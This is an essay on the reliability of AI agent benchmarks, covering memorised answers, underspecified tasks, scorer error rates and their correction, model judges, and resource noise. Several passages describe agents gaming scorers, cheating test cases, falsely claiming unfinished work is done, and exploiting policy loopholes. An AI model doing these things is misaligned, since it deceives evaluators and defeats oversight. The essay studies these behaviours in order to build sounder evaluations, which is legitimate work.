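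Claude's example is weaker than it looks. Claude quoted, word for word, a comment and some lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. But the gold patch only deletes those lines, so they were already in the code that every agent receives. The answer shows that Claude had seen Astropy's code, and the question it was given already described the behaviour that the repair removed.

The evidence shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model had memorised or how far scores would fall without them, so we can't tell how much of the 95.5% depends on memory. Memory helps most where the tests are narrow, because a model that has memorised the gold patch has also memorised the name the tests require. A benchmark with such tests can therefore mark down a capable model that hasn't seen the answers and reward one that has.

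OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation five months later. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. A separate review with five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder describes one task whose instructions specify a single space while the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

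### A solver who sees only the instructions

The most direct way to test whether the instructions suffice is to have someone who has seen neither the reference solution nor the scorer solve the task in the same environment as an agent. Such a solver would probably have exposed the pyreverse problem on the first attempt, by writing a sound fix with a different function name and getting an import error. Three engineers reviewed that problem in 2024 and let it through. Reviewers can easily think a description is complete when they only read it, but a solver is much more likely to notice a missing detail because their solution fails without it.

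A failure is hard to interpret because the solver may not be good enough. For each failed attempt, Bercovich asks whether the task was hard or unfair. One way to decide is to show the solver the reference solution afterwards and ask which parts a competent person could not have worked out. A pass is easier to interpret, but it shows only that the instructions were enough for someone with that solver's background.

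Using a model to check whether a task's instructions suffice is cheaper than using a person, but a model's success on a public task is poor evidence that they do. GPT-5.2 passed the Django problem using information missing from the description. Models are better suited to checking the instructions of new, private tasks.

Designers can also do part of the check without running a solver. For each value that the oracle sends to a tool or puts in its answer, they can record whether it came from the instructions, an earlier tool result or general knowledge. If a value came from none of these, an agent would have to guess it.

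A task can fairly leave out details that can be inferred from the project's code. Programmers who join a project, for example, are expected to follow its naming habits. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each project's code so that they could distinguish details that nearby files make clear from those nobody could infer. Ding (2026) makes the same distinction in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, using a program that traces every name, file path and fixed text a test depends on. In SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of larger software changes, 25 of 98 graded tasks had a test that needed a name or path an agent could neither read nor infer. The parts of a project with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable parts without one.

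### Several different correct solutions

The complete reference solution passes, but when Ding altered it so that it lacked just one of the hidden names, the tests for that part of the project no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases. Across four further benchmarks, Ding found such gaps between descriptions and tests in a third or more of the tasks described by release notes or language-model summaries, but almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

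Solutions from different people are a stronger check on a scorer than altered copies of one solution. If a scorer rejects 30% of correct solutions, five independent ones have only a 17% chance of all passing (0.7⁵). This calculation doesn't work for the oracle, which is rarely independent of the scorer. DeployBench's paper calls its reference deployments independently constructed, but the team also used them to design the scorers, so the two may share assumptions. The team took some precautions, such as making the scorers check more than one place for output files. Failed attempts by agents are another source of solutions. Bercovich turns the log of one into a script and steps through it to see whether the agent or the test was wrong.

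When a correct solution fails, the designer can loosen the scorer or add to the instructions. *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks* (Wu, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must simulate photosynthesis in a leaf. Wu's coding assistant varied the reference solution, using other constants and equations that plant scientists could defend, and some of these versions failed badly. The assistant suggested that the task was a guessing game. Wu didn't want to put the constants in the instructions, because any good coding agent could then complete the task without knowing any plant science.

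The solution was to name the family of models to reproduce and leave the agent to find the equations and constants. An expert who prefers a different model now knows which one the task requires, but still has to do the scientific work. Adding a sentence that gives the function's name would fix the pyreverse problem in the same way. Testing the finished diagram instead would be better, because the user who reported the bug cared about the diagram, not the function's name.

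Others can make such repairs only if they know which tasks are faulty. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that OpenAI published the findings of both its audits but not its verdicts on individual tasks. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with a record of what reviewers found, the hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on the tasks known to be cleaner.

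## Scorer reliability: the same verdict and the right verdict

An oracle run tests the scorer's verdict on one correct attempt. Agents will make thousands of other attempts, many of them wrong and some correct in ways nobody foresaw. The remaining target in *How to Arbitrarily Increase the Difficulty of Agent Evaluation Sets*, "deterministic scorer = 100%", could mean that the verdicts on those attempts are *repeatable* (the same each time) or that they are *correct*.

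A correct scorer is always repeatable, because the right verdict on a recorded attempt never changes. But repeatability doesn't guarantee correctness, since a program that passes every attempt, including failed ones, is also repeatable.

### A repeatable scorer that is often wrong

Lu publishes a short function that checks whether an agent changed its strategy after an error. It finds the first call to a given tool that returned a given error, then reports a new strategy if any later call to that tool has different arguments from that first call.

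Suppose `npm install` has just failed because the agent needs approval to use the network, and suppose the environment also has a separate tool for offline installs. The function treats the agent's next call like this:

| Next call | Function reports a new strategy | Really a new strategy |
|---|---|---|
| `npm install` again | No | No |
| `npm ci --offline` | Yes | Yes |
| `npm install --verbose`, the same install with more messages | Yes | No |
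| `ls`, which lists the files in a folder | Yes | No |
| The separate offline tool | No | Yes |

The function will give these five verdicts every time, and three of them are wrong.

An agent couldn't pass Lu's installation task just by listing the files, because the scorer also requires the offline command by name. The function matters more when the agent has to think of the alternative itself. In another of Lu's examples, an automatic check rejects the agent's code change for leaking a secret, and the agent has to submit a different change. The function would count adding a blank line as a new strategy, but it would not count removing the secret with a command-line editor, because that is a different tool.

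The post's other published function searches the whole trajectory for a required call but ignores when the agent made it. An agent could run the tests before installing the libraries and still pass, even though it never tested the libraries it installed.

Lu values deterministic scorers because they make failures easy to inspect. A designer who notices a wrong verdict can reproduce it, find the faulty line and correct it. But rerunning the scorer won't reveal a mistake or average it out. A function that wrongly counts `ls` as a new strategy will do so every time it scores the same transcript. If a scorer instead errs at random on 10% of its verdicts, a majority vote of three independent verdicts errs on only 2.8%.

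### How scorer errors change a score

The effect on the score depends on two error rates and on how often the agent really succeeds. Let p be the agent's true success rate, s the share of correct attempts that the scorer accepts, and f the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. The observed pass rate q is then:

q = ps + (1 − p)f

Here, ps counts the correct attempts that pass, and (1 − p)f counts the false passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this relationship to language-model scorers, but it holds for any scorer.

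A scorer that accepts 95% of correct attempts and 3% of wrong ones sounds respectable. These are its results for three agents:

| True success | Observed pass rate | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| 40% | 39.8% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 76.6% | 0.8% |

In every thousand attempts, the weakest agent gets 50 right, and 47 or 48 of those pass. Of its 950 wrong attempts, 28 or 29 also pass. The strongest agent makes only 200 wrong attempts, of which about 6 pass, but the scorer wrongly fails 40 of its 800 correct ones. The scorer therefore overstates the weakest agent's success rate by about half, at 7.6% instead of 5%, and slightly understates the strongest agent's, at 76.6% instead of 80%.

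The two kinds of error cancel when p = f / (1 − s + f), which is 37.5% for this scorer. Lu's 40% ceiling is close to that, so a designer checking a benchmark against it would get an almost correct total from this scorer, even though about one in 22 passes would be false.

A scorer that is good enough for an easy benchmark may be useless for a hard one, because most attempts at a hard benchmark are wrong and each wrong attempt could be passed by mistake. If a scorer accepts 95% of correct attempts and no more than a tenth of its passes may be false, it can accept at most about 0.56% of wrong attempts when true success is 5%. When true success is 80%, it can accept up to 42% of them.

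#### Correcting the score

Designers who know both error rates can work backwards from the observed pass rate. Rewriting the formula as q = f + p(s − f) and solving for p gives:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

For the weakest agent, the correction gives (0.076 − 0.03) / (0.95 − 0.03) = 0.05, its true success rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it with s and f estimated from human-labelled attempts.

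Those estimates are often too rough for a hard benchmark. If the scorer accepts 3 of 100 attempts labelled wrong, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. With an observed pass rate of 7.6%, the agent's true success rate could be anything from zero to 7.4%, even if s is known exactly. At the upper end of the interval, f exceeds q and the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction for a model that compared reviewers' reports, sets negative results to zero.

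The correction also becomes unstable when s and f are close (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). For a scorer that accepts 60% of correct attempts and 50% of wrong ones, a one-point change in the observed pass rate moves the corrected rate by ten points.

A deeper problem is that s and f may differ between agents. If they are the same for every agent, a better agent always gets a higher expected score, because q rises with p. But suppose a scorer rejects every obvious failure and accepts 20% of near misses. If near misses make up 5% of a weak agent's wrong attempts and 50% of a strong agent's, f is 1% for the weak agent and 10% for the strong one. A designer who measured f on last year's weaker agents would then correct this year's scores by too little.

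Even a perfect correction fixes only the total. It doesn't show which passes were false, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to study successful trajectories or train a model on them.

### What a clean record proves

Designers sometimes report that a scorer made no mistakes in testing. After n independent trials without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. If a scorer accepts a share f of wrong attempts, the chance that it accepts none of n independent ones is (1 − f)ⁿ, and setting that chance to 5% and solving for f gives about 3/n.

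Three hundred trials without an error are therefore still consistent with an error rate of about 1%. If an agent succeeds on 5% of attempts and the scorer accepts 95% of correct ones, a false-pass rate f of 1% means that one in six passes is false. Showing that f is below 0.56% would take about 540 wrong attempts with no false passes.

The rule assumes the trials are independent and resemble the attempts agents will make, so three hundred copies of one wrong attempt count as a single trial. Correct attempts need to be counted separately, because a scorer that fails every attempt never passes a wrong one.

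### Test cases for a scorer

Test cases should therefore include several kinds of correct and wrong attempts. For the refund task, in which the agent has to issue store credit for a late return, a basic set might look like this:

| Kind of case | Example | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Follows the scripted path and issues the credit | Pass |
| No-op | Does nothing | Fail |
| Correct variant | Opens the policy before the order, and calls the credit a voucher | Pass |
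| Near miss | Issues the right amount to the wrong customer | Fail |
| Attempt to cheat | Writes "credit issued" in the order notes without issuing it | Fail |

Each kind exposes faults that the others miss. The no-op would have exposed the fault in τ-bench's airline tasks. Correct variants expose checks that are too narrow, and near misses expose those that are too loose. Designers should report the error rate for each kind separately, since many easy no-ops can keep the combined rate low even when the scorer often misjudges near misses.

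Attempts to cheat deserve their own group because they can defeat a scorer that handles honest mistakes well. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reports that its automated auditor found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks.

#### ERP-Bench: two controls on every task

*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, May 2026) introduces ERP-Bench, which has 300 tasks in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders, stock and manufacturing. The oracle gets full credit on all 300 tasks, as Lu's targets require. A no-op agent, a control that Lu leaves out, gets zero on all of them.

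The way the tasks are built makes this agreement likely. Experts describe a type of business problem, and an engineer turns the description into a set of mathematical constraints and a goal, such as meeting every deadline at the lowest cost. A solver finds an optimal plan, and a program generates the instruction, the starting database, the oracle and the scorer from the same specification, so an update to the instruction can't leave the scorer out of date.

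The scorer passes any final state that satisfies the constraints and matches the lowest possible cost. It doesn't compare the agent's plan with the oracle's, so if two suppliers offer the same price and delivery time, the agent may use either. This should prevent many of the false fails that come from accepting only one solution.

Single-source construction can't catch a mistake in the source. If the specification leaves out a rule about deliveries, the oracle will ignore the rule and the scorer won't check it, so the two will still agree. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge this and use two further checks. A language model compares the instruction, database, oracle, scorer and constraints for contradictions. The designers also flag any attempt that satisfies every constraint at a lower cost than the solver's optimum, which should be impossible.

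The 300 clean no-op runs are not 300 independent trials, because the tasks come from only 29 workflow patterns and a fault in one pattern could affect every task built from it. If each pattern counts as one trial, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 10%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would give. A no-op is also the easiest wrong attempt to reject. A plan that meets every deadline but buys from a forbidden supplier would be a much harder test.

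The models reached fully optimal plans in 17.4% of their attempts. If the scorer passed 10% of wrong attempts, more than half of those successes would be false. I doubt the rate is anywhere near that high, but my reason is that the scorers run an average of 56 checks on easy tasks and 123 on hard ones, not that the no-op agent scored zero.

#### VerifierBench: variants, near misses and attacks

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) provides a larger collection of test cases. It combines tasks from existing agent benchmarks with attempts written so that their correctness was known in advance. The final set has 222 tasks and 4,993 attempts: 222 reference solutions, 1,344 correct variants, 2,629 ordinary errors and 798 attacks on the scorer.

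Before using the benchmarks' own scorers as a standard, the team tested them in six ways. They ran each scorer on every case and compared its verdict with the expected one to test correctness, and reran it on the same case from the same starting state to test repeatability. They also changed individual checks in each scorer to see whether the verdict changed on at least one test case. If deleting a check changes no verdict, the test cases don't cover that check.

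The team dropped 45 of its 267 initial tasks because the original benchmark was faulty. Thirty-five came from Terminal-Bench, where the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In three tasks from SWE-bench, an empty test report earned full credit, so an agent could pass by doing nothing. Only one of the 45 was dropped for inconsistent verdicts, so a check for repeatability alone would have missed nearly all of these faults.

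Yin and colleagues then asked 19 models to write scorers, giving them only what an agent solving the task would receive. The models' scorers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong attempts but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of correct ones. GPT-6 Astra's scorers did best overall, accepting 67.4% of correct attempts and 5.4% of wrong ones. On a benchmark where agents truly succeed 5% of the time, a scorer with those rates would pass 8.5% of attempts, and about 60% of those passes would be false.

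Most false fails came from scorers that rejected every attempt at a task. In one banking task, the agent has to handle a customer who wants to close a credit card. GPT-6 Astra's scorer left a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes off its list of permitted tools. All nine correct attempts used the lookup, so the scorer rejected them. Astra had tried to test the scorer on a correct attempt but ran out of its testing allowance, so it submitted a scorer that had never passed an attempt.

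Other scorers passed the model's own tests because the model tested them only on solutions that shared its assumptions. A scorer can also resist cheating and still reject correct work. On tasks scored by checking a database or other end state, GPT-5.6 Sol's scorers accepted none of the attacks but only 23% of correct attempts.

Zhang and colleagues likewise found in *Veritas* that model-written scorers err mainly by rejecting correct work. The two papers share several authors, so this is not fully independent support. Both also measure agreement with a benchmark's official scorer after screening, so if the screening missed a fault, the wrong verdicts it causes are counted as correct.

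#### Repairing a scorer without breaking it

Adding tests can reduce false passes, but each new test can create false fails. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a way to limit those false fails. The researchers collected code changes that passed a task's tests, had two models look for wrong ones, and turned the inputs that exposed a mistake into new tests. They kept a new test only if the reference solution and every other change not marked as wrong passed it. This left 493 new tests on 143 tasks.

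The method depends on those labels. When two of the researchers checked 15 of the supposedly wrong changes by hand, one agreed that 10 were wrong and the other that 12 were. If a change was actually correct, a test designed to reject it may also reject other correct work.

### Errors that audits have found

Published benchmarks have had scorer errors large enough to change their results. Zhu and colleagues measured several of these errors in 2025. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and the scorer compares each program's output with a reference program's. The tests varied the numbers in the input but never its shape or its layout in memory, so programs that worked for only one shape or layout passed. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the rate of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. False passes can raise a score by at most f, the share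 of wrong programs that the scorer accepts, so f must have been at least about 31%.

Scoring errors overstated agents' success by an estimated 1.4 to 5.2 points in WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites. For some tasks, the scorer checked only whether the agent's reply contained the right answer, so an agent could pass by listing many possible answers. For tasks with no valid answer, a model judge accepted an empty reply.

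A scorer can also become wrong without anyone editing it. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of OSWorld's 46 web-browser tasks no longer worked because the websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This lowered one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points. The maintainers may have corrected the benchmark since then.

In May 2026, VentureBeat reported a more recent audit by the company Datacurve, which drew 30 tasks at random from each of two coding benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. Datacurve then used a model to judge whether each attempt had solved the problem. According to the report, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE.

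The wording suggests that 8.5% is f and 24% is 1 − s, so an agent that truly solved 60% of the tasks would score about 49%. But audits sometimes report errors as a share of all attempts, in which case the scorer would be much worse. If half of all attempts were correct, false fails on 24% of all attempts would mean that the tests rejected 48% of the correct ones, and the false-pass rate would be 17%. The other weakness is the model judge, because its mistakes would be counted as mistakes by the tests.

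Human reviewers have confirmed that SWE-Bench Pro has both kinds of fault. OpenAI's audit found narrow tests, wide tests and tests that check too little. Human reviewers named checking too little as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while the investigating agents named it in 4.1%. These are percentages of tasks, not attempts, so they can't confirm Datacurve's rates.

#### When errors change the ranking

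If a scorer makes the same errors for every agent, the scores will be wrong but the agents' ranking will stay the same. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found something close to this in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where 28 of the 89 tasks had faults in their instructions, environments or scorers. Repairing these faults raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean no change.

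That is reassuring for someone who only wants to know which agent is better. But Lu's 40% ceiling depends on the score itself, and an agent that scored 35% before the repairs could score 47% afterwards. Rankings aren't always stable either. Zhu and colleagues cite work on SWE-bench Verified in which stronger tests showed that 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard were wrong.

#### Sorting the failures

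A recorded failure can have several causes, and an audit has to separate them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts failures into four groups: the agent really failed, the scorer rejected a correct result, the task was broken, or the record doesn't contain enough evidence to tell. Without the last group, reviewers would have to guess, and their guesses would end up in the error rates.

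Sorting trajectories by verdict and cause is difficult. Two models from different companies independently labelled 150 trajectories and disagreed about the verdict or the cause in 74. People reviewed all 74, along with 30 on which the models had agreed.

### Unstable tests and uneven machines

A scorer written in code can still give different verdicts on the same work. A test that requires a web page to load within two seconds may pass on a fast machine and fail on a slow one, even though the page is the same. Yin and colleagues found a Terminal-Bench task whose scorer, over 27 runs on an identical attempt, sometimes passed it and sometimes failed it.

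A few repeat runs will expose only the most inconsistent tests. Zhang and colleagues list five requirements for trusting an official scorer, one of which is that three runs agree. If a test gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, three independent runs will still agree about 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³).

Designers also need to identify where the variation comes from. Scoring one saved end state several times isolates the scorer. Repeating the agent's recorded commands on fresh machines tests the environment as well. Running the agent again adds the agent's own variation, which is often large and which even a perfectly repeatable scorer would not reduce. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used.

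#### The same agent on a bigger machine

Computing resources can shift a score even when the scorer judges every end state correctly. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing system, most of them unrelated to the model.

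The cause was how the two systems enforced memory limits. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated the recommendation as a strict limit and shut down any task that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system allowed tasks to exceed it briefly.

Anthropic then ran the same model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit. System errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. Raising resources to three times the recommended level cut errors to 2.1% but didn't change the success rate by more than chance would explain, since most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.

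Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4 points, because the extra memory let agents use methods that had been impossible. In one task that requires fitting a statistical model, some agents begin by installing a large set of data-analysis libraries. Under a strict limit, this uses up the memory before they have written any code. Other agents write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory.

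This second effect is less clearly an error than a crash is, because a benchmark may reasonably reward an agent for working within a small budget. The limit is then part of the task, so people need to know it. Anthropic recommends stating both the resources each task is guaranteed and a higher level at which the system will stop it, with the gap chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain.

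The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences of less than 3 points between agents unless the setups are documented and match. Anthropic tested its own models most thoroughly, so the exact figures may not carry over to other companies' models.

Terminal-Bench has since adopted the method. For version 4.0, its maintainers ran tasks with plenty of spare resources to find settings that wouldn't affect the results, gave every task an eight-hour limit, and corrected 19 tasks that were unstable or badly specified. They also introduced version numbers that show whether they can rescore saved attempts, because only a scorer changed, or have to run the agents again, because the agent's environment changed.

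### Code or a model as the scorer

Lu argues that code should score trajectories because questions such as whether an agent called a forbidden tool have definite answers. Lu would reserve model judges for tests of writing and other work where quality is a matter of opinion. The evidence mostly supports Lu on questions that code can answer, though it is more mixed than the post suggests.

*OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in desktop programs, provides the most direct comparison of a code scorer and a model judge with human verdicts. People judged 120 completed attempts. The code scorer agreed with them on 113 and the model judge on 95.

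The model worked from the agent's written record and screenshots, where important mistakes can be tiny. For example, an agent might type two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of putting them in neighbouring cells. The screen looks almost right, but code that reads the file detects the mistake.

A model had also helped make the scoring code this accurate. The researchers ran 450 practice tasks, compared the code's verdicts with a model's, and found at least one disagreement on 159. The code was at fault in 76 of these, and an automated repair process fixed 68. On the 120 attempts that people had judged, the repairs raised the code's agreement with the human verdicts from 85.2% to about 94%. Before the repairs, the code had been right on about 102 attempts, only seven more than the model judge, so most of its final lead came from fixing mistakes that a model had helped find.

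#### How repeatable model judges are

Model judges have a reputation for giving inconsistent verdicts. In an experiment in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two answers to each of 50 questions ten times, using the setting that should minimise randomness. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 questions, and its average rate of changed verdicts was 6.4%.

That figure varies with the judge and the question. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether agents had been honest about work they left unfinished. Code first established which files each agent had read, and the judge then chose among three descriptions of the agent's report. The judge gave eight verdicts on each of 774 attempts, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Judges are probably more consistent when they answer a narrow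 question with the facts already established than when they decide which answer is better.

A repeatable judge may still be a bad one, as with Lu's function. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ran judges repeatedly on pairs of answers and also swapped the answers' order. The small model Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable, matching its own majority verdict 99.5% of the time on one set of questions. But swapping the answers changed its verdict on 18.9% of those questions, and on 36.7% of a harder set. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 3.5% and 2.0%. Since the better answer doesn't depend on the order, every changed verdict means at least one of the two verdicts was wrong.

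#### How often model judges are right

For agents that operate mobile phones, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that the best judge for each of five benchmarks was right on 88.3% to 95.1% of attempts. Choosing a judge by its results on other benchmarks lowered accuracy by up to 4.5 points. Judges sometimes missed successes because they relied too heavily on the last screenshot, or because the change was in a setting that no screenshot showed.

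Judge models have particular trouble with agents that report success falsely. Advani tested five judge models on attempts from τ²-bench in which the agent said it had finished. Each judge was scored on how often it rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing would give 50%. No judge scored above 65% with any of the instructions tried. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification made no useful difference.

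But code can't recognise a good solution that its author didn't anticipate. Anthropic describes a τ²-bench task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the designers had planned, but the scorer marked the attempt as a failure. An airline might also count this as a failure, since companies don't usually want their agents to look for loopholes. A person or a model can at least consider whether such a solution should pass, while code applies whatever answer its author assumed.

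Many benchmarks need both code and a model to score results. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) requires code whenever the result consists of files, data fields, shapes, program state or behaviour that an automated test can check. Where that isn't possible, the task's author writes narrow yes-or-no questions for a model to answer, often with a reference image. Designers still have to measure s and f for those questions, because the model can answer even a narrow question wrongly.

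Those measurements usually treat human verdicts as the truth, but people make mistakes too. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 attempts that the human labellers of an earlier benchmark had marked as successes, and found that eight were failures. In one, the agent was supposed to open the item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot. A perfect scorer would have rejected all eight, so when compared with the original labels, it would have appeared to reject 27% of correct attempts.

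## Low baseline success, and whether the three targets are enough

The last target in *How to Arbitrarily Increase the Difficulty of Agent Evaluation Sets* is that a strong model with a minimal harness should pass fewer than 40% of the tasks in each facet. To check this, a designer has to choose a model, its settings, a harness and a number of attempts. Each choice can move the pass rate from one side of 40% to the other, even if the scorer judges every attempt correctly.

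### Which model, which harness, how many attempts

Models that count as "strong" can have very different success rates. Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 the next day. On an October leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 4.0, Grok passed 37.6% of tasks and Opus 64.8%, each in its own developer's coding product. A designer who tested only Grok would have concluded that the benchmark met the target. Since the target is a maximum success rate, the sensible reference is the strongest model available, with its name and the date next to the score.

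Many models also have a setting that controls how much effort they put into a task. The same page lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.3% on OSWorld 2.0 with maximum effort and 36.9% with high effort.

The harness usually matters less. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a plain harness from the benchmark's developers. For Claude Fable 5, the gap between Claude Code and Terminus 2 was 2.7 points, which could be chance.

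But Terminus 2 passes only text to the model, which makes some tasks nearly impossible. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* is a set of 82 hard tasks from 29 existing benchmarks, and its developers ran each model both in Terminus 2 and in a harness that can show it images. When only one of the two runs solved a task that depended on reading a figure, a photograph or a chessboard, the run with images was the successful one 12 of the 13 times. On all other tasks the two were almost even, at 37 to 39. Lu wants a minimal harness so that it doesn't do the model's work, but if the harness can't show images, a chart-reading facet will have a low baseline however well the model reads charts.

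When a model attempts each task several times, its success rate can be calculated in different ways. Suppose it makes three attempts at each task, with a 30% chance of passing each time. Its average pass rate is 30%, but it passes 66% of tasks at least once (1 − 0.7³) and 3% all three times (0.3³). Anthropic calls the 66% figure pass@3 and the 3% figure pass^3. Lu doesn't say which of the three rates should stay below 40%. The average is the natural reading, because it doesn't tend to rise or fall as the designer adds attempts.

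### Why the target applies to each facet

An average can hide a facet that models have already solved. If a benchmark has seven equal facets, and a model passes 25% of the tasks in six of them and 95% in the seventh, its overall score is 35%. That score makes the benchmark look hard, even though a seventh of its tasks are too easy for the model.

Real scores vary in the same way, though less. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks from scientists' own research, and Claude Opus 5 led at release with 30.0% overall. But Terminal-Bench reports that in the mathematical sciences Opus 5 came behind both GPT-5.6 Sol (31.4%) and Claude Fable 5 (33.3%), which scored only 21.4% overall. A mathematician who chose a model by overall score would therefore pick Opus 5 over two models that scored higher in their field.

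Splitting a benchmark into facets leaves few tasks in each, which makes it hard to tell whether a facet meets the target. Lu suggests about 20 task variants per facet. If a model passes 8 of 20 independent tasks, it scores 40%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from about 22% to 61%, so the facet could be very hard or mostly solved. With 20 tasks, the top of the interval falls below 40% only if the model passes three or fewer.

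Testing seven facets at once makes it more likely that at least one result will mislead by chance. If the true pass rate is 30% in every facet, which is under the target, each facet still has a 23% chance of showing 8 or more passes out of 20. The chance that at least one of the seven misses the target is then 84%. A designer who rewrites that facet is probably responding to noise. Conversely, a facet with a true rate of 45% has a 25% chance of appearing to meet the target.

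To show that a facet with an observed success rate of 30% has a true rate below 40%, a designer needs about 93 tasks for that facet, or roughly 650 across seven facets. Few agent benchmarks are that large. A more modest claim, such as "the model passed 6 of these 20 tasks", needs no confidence interval but doesn't extend to other tasks of the same kind.

Running the same tasks more often doesn't solve this. Five attempts at each of 20 tasks produce 100 results, which give a more precise estimate of how the model does on those 20 tasks but not of how it would do on others. The October leaderboard gives Opus 5.5 a margin of ±3.1 points, which covers only the variation between runs. If the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 were a random sample of terminal work, the uncertainty about terminal work in general could be as much as ±12 points.

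The 20 tasks may not be independent either. Lu's recipe starts with five handwritten tasks per facet and creates variants by adding timeouts, refusals and other obstacles. If the variants of one original tend to pass or fail together, the effective sample size is closer to 5 than 20, and 2 passes out of 5 give an interval from 12% to 77%.

### When no attempt passes

Broken tasks can also lower a baseline. In its guide to agent evaluations, Anthropic warns that a frontier model's failure to pass a task in any of 100 attempts is "most often a signal of a broken task, not an incapable agent". The guide gives no count to support "most often", but the claim is consistent with Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, which reports that no task in Terminal-Bench remained unsolved after its maintainers repaired the faulty ones. Models were improving at the same time, which may explain part of the change.

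The warning justifies inspecting a task but not deleting it. The oracles passed all four ContractBench tasks that every model failed, so those tasks may simply be hard.

Even when the tasks are sound, a score of zero contains little information. It doesn't distinguish between two models that both score zero, or show whether they nearly succeeded or made no progress. Zero passes on 20 independent tasks is also consistent with a true pass rate of up to 14%.

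A few passes without shortcuts are also useful because they prove that the instructions and tool results contain enough information to solve the task. Oracle success doesn't prove this, because the oracle gets its solution from the task's author. A facet with a baseline of 20% is therefore easier to trust than one with a baseline of zero, provided someone has checked how the model passed.

### Choosing hard tasks also chooses broken ones

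The easiest way to get a low baseline is to write many tasks, run a strong model and keep the ones it fails. Suppose a designer has 1,000 candidate tasks, of which 50 are broken in a way that makes every attempt fail. The model solves 80% of the other 950 and fails the remaining 190. Adding the 50 broken tasks gives a benchmark of 240, of which 21% are broken, compared with 5% of the candidates.

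In general, if b is the share of candidates that are broken and m is the share of sound tasks the model solves, then:

broken share of the benchmark = b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − m))

As models improve, m rises and the sound failures disappear, while the broken tasks stay:

| Sound tasks solved | Sound tasks left | Broken tasks left | Broken share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 570 | 50 | 8% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
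| 95% | 47 or 48 | 50 | 51% |
| 99% | 9 or 10 | 50 | 84% |

The designer's care in writing tasks is the same in every row. Only the model has changed.

An oracle run removes some of the broken tasks. If it catches 30 of the 50, the broken share falls from 21% to about 10% in the second row and from 51% to about 30% in the third. The remaining 20 probably have requirements that only the reference solution meets, such as a function name missing from the instructions. Building a benchmark from tasks the model fails tends to exclude tasks whose scorers are too lenient, because the model passes them, and to keep tasks whose scorers reject good work.

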